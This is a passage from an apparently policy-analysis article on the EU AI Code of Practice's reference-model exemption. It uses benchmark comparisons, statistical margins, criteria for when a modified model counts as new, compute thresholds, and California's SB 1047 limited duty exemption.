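| Mistral Large | 0.051 | 8.0 points, MATH level 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.195 | 4.5 points, MATH level 5 |
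| Nova Pro | 0.254 | 1.6 points, MATH level 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.500 | 0.5 points, GPQA Diamond |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 1.503 | 6.1 points, GPQA Diamond |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.927 | 0.1 points, MATH level 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.745 | 25.7 points, MATH level 5 |

The two small Llama models are probably on this list only because of faulty mathematics scores. If the rule ignored leads of up to two points, Nova Pro, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B would also pass, bringing the total to 20 models.

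Errors that make a score too low are more dangerous here, because they can qualify a model for lighter duties. DeepSeek-R1 is among the 17 models that qualify, because its failed run left it below GPT-4o on every benchmark.

The strictness of the every-benchmark rule also depends on which benchmarks are chosen. With MMLU-Pro and HumanEval alone, 26 models would pass, including Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which have higher composite scores than GPT-4o. Adding a benchmark can't make the rule easier to pass, so a provider has a reason to use few. It also has a reason to prefer saturated ones, because they would hide the new model's lead. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks to limit this, but doesn't name any.

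The trial's scores can also be used to test the kind of case Campos describes, where a company has assessed its larger model and wants lighter duties for a smaller one.

| Reference model | Smaller model | Does the smaller model score higher anywhere? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Yes, by 4.5 points on MATH level 5 and 0.5 on GPQA Diamond |
| o1-preview | o1-mini | Yes, by 15.0 points on MATH level 5 |
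| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Sonnet | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3 Haiku | Yes, by 6.5 points on MATH level 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No |
| Nova Pro | Nova Lite | Yes, by 1.8 points on HumanEval |
| Nova Pro | Nova Micro | No |

All eight smaller models have lower composite scores than their reference models, but only four pass on every benchmark. Some of the exceptions may be errors. Claude 3 Haiku's mathematics score is more than double that of the larger Claude 3 Sonnet, which is hard to believe. But a smaller model can really be better at a skill its developer concentrated on. The provider of such a model would have to argue that the extra skill doesn't materially increase the risk, which is easier for school mathematics than for programming.

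### How much room to leave for chance

Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the reference model, and ties are rare. It has a 50% chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. With four independent benchmarks, the chance that it scores higher on at least one is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 94\%$$

With ten benchmarks, a model equal to the reference would have a 99.9% chance of failing a strict version of the rule, and testing on more benchmarks would raise that chance. With a composite score, the same model would pass half the time, however many benchmarks the provider used.

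The margin of error is meant to solve this, but it would have to be quite large. For an equal model to pass all four tests 95% of the time, the rule would have to allow a lead of about 2.2 standard errors on each. On MMLU-Pro that is less than one percentage point. On GPQA Diamond it is almost eight points for a model near GPT-4o's level, even when both models answer the same questions, which is too much to call "negligible". With that margin, a model really four points better at science and equal at everything else would pass 83% of the time.

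However, the Code also calls for "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and missing information, which suggests that the new model should score clearly below the reference model. The Code doesn't specify the size of either margin. If the safety margin were one standard error on each of four benchmarks, a model would have to be about 2.6 standard errors weaker on all of them to have an 80% chance of passing. On GPQA Diamond, 2.6 standard errors is about nine points.

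The clause is therefore easiest to use when the new model is much weaker than the reference model at everything. When the two models are similar in strength, the result depends on how the provider balances the two margins. Larger benchmarks would help more than any choice of margin in that case.

### Arguments for and against the clause

Campos calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and presents it as one of the provisions that keep the Code focused on the most advanced models. The clause spares companies from repeating expensive work on models that add little risk, so they can put that effort into their strongest model. This fits the Code's principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, includes the exemption in its rules on outside access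 and on reassessment every six months.

One objection is that the clause favours companies that already have a strong model. Suppose a large company has assessed its flagship and also releases a small model, while a start-up's only model is exactly as capable as that small one. The large company can use its flagship as the reference model, but the start-up needs to know enough about another company's model to use it as a reference. The start-up may therefore have more to do for a model that poses the same risk. The Code offers small companies some help, such as support from the AI Office in finding outside evaluators.

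The clause also spreads mistakes, because if the assessment of the reference model missed a danger, every model that relies on it may have the same danger. Outside evaluators will have had less chance to find it. When a reference model loses its status, the provider of a model that relied on it has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped. The dependent model can stay on the market during those six months, which is as long as the interval between reviews in the proposal for classifying models.

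Outsiders may not be able to tell when a company uses the clause, because companies don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies. The AI Office gets the company's reasoning, but independent researchers can't check the choice of benchmarks or the margin unless the company publishes them.

If each new model could be slightly stronger than its reference model and then become the reference for the next, small increases could add up to a much stronger model that nobody had fully assessed. The Code seems to prevent this, because a newer model can become a reference only after completing the full risk assessment. But this works only if the AI Office does not accept a reduced assessment as a full one.

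### When the reference model is the original

Many companies modify an existing model instead of training their own, so the natural reference model is the original. The question is whether the modified model is different enough to be a new model, with a new provider who has to comply with the Act. The Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible after a modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025).

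One of the JRC's external studies looks for an answer in the model's behaviour. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose measuring both models' abilities in four areas, using the difficulty scale from their companion study, and adding up the differences. If $C_{o,i}$ is the original's level in area *i* and $C_{a,i}$ the altered model's, then

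$$d = \sum_i |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

An alternative to adding up the differences is to use only the largest one. Suppose the original model is at level 4 in every area. One modification raises all four levels by 0.2, and another raises only quantitative reasoning, by 0.6. The first is the bigger change if the differences are summed (0.8 against 0.6), but the smaller one if only the largest difference counts (0.2 against 0.6). Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum, partly because successive changes in the same direction add up, so a company can't hide a large change by making it in small steps.

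They also consider comparing the two models' answers to individual questions, since models with equal scores can get different questions right. Two models will agree on some questions by chance, so the measure corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

For example, if two models each get 80% of a set of four-option questions right, they would agree on about 65% of them even if unrelated. If they actually agree on 90%, κ is about 0.71, where 1 means complete agreement. Pacchiardi and colleagues think this method is better for detecting narrow changes, but prefer the ability levels because a general-purpose model is defined by its range of tasks. They set no threshold for either method and regard the choice of threshold as a policy decision.

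Neither measure would work for claiming lighter duties, because both measure the size of a change without showing whether the model got better or worse. Ability levels also miss changes in a model's tendencies. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding tendencies to the comparison, but leave the details to later work.

The Commission chose a test that takes less work, based on training compute. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25, which is more than the Act's threshold for a whole model.

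Few companies that fine-tune a model this large will use that much compute, but a modification can change behaviour considerably with far less. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that some fine-tuning methods are much more efficient than others, and that removing an ability is easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects. They propose modifying several models to different degrees and checking whether compute predicts the change in their abilities, but don't report having run this experiment.

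A different rule applies when the original provider modifies its own model. Under the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by METR, later development from the same large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider doesn't have a new model. The Code still requires the provider to update its report if the model's capabilities change materially. Giving the model extra tools or more computation when it answers can be enough to require an update, although Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count either as modifying the model.

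The issue also extends beyond general-purpose models. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that someone who modifies an AI system so that it becomes high-risk may become its new provider, which can also create work for the original provider.

### California's earlier attempt

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 used benchmark comparisons both to bring models under its rules and to exempt them. An early version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, it also covered models that developers could reasonably expect to perform similarly on "commonly used benchmarks". This second test would have covered a model that reached the same level with less compute.

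SB 1047 didn't name a reference model. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, a LessWrong post written while the bill was changing, describes the standard as the performance of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* put that amount above the estimated compute of GPT-4 and of Google's Gemini models at the time, so a developer might have had to guess how a model that didn't exist would score. The standard would also have stayed at the 2024 level as models improved.

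The exemption resembled the EU's later clause. A developer could claim it before training began if it expected the model to score lower on benchmarks, and be no more capable, than an existing model that was outside the rules or already exempt. The early text called this a "positive safety determination", and an April amendment, shown in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), renamed it a "limited duty exemption". An exempt model could serve as the reference for the next, but each had to score lower than the last, so small increases couldn't add up. Its weakness was relying on the developer's forecast, whereas the EU's clause requires test results.

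Neither comparison remained in the bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* lists amendments that removed the exemption, let a state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027, and required outside audits from 2028. Some of the bill's supporters regretted the loss of the exemption. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi argued that it had worked extremely well at sparing harmless models, and that opponents had wilfully misrepresented it. *Thoughts on SB 1047* concluded that removing the exemption made the bill more costly without making anyone safer.

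The final bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, responsibility for a modified model passed to the company that fine-tuned it if that company spent more than $10 million and used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. California's compute threshold for fine-tuning was close to the EU's one-third rule for an original model trained with 10^26 operations, but it didn't depend on the original's size. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

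Thezvi had also warned that the cost condition would weaken the law over time. As computing got cheaper, $100 million would buy more than 10^26 operations, so developers could train larger models that the law didn't cover. Better algorithms would make those models even stronger. The original benchmark test would have covered these models once they matched the 2024 standard, however little they cost to train.
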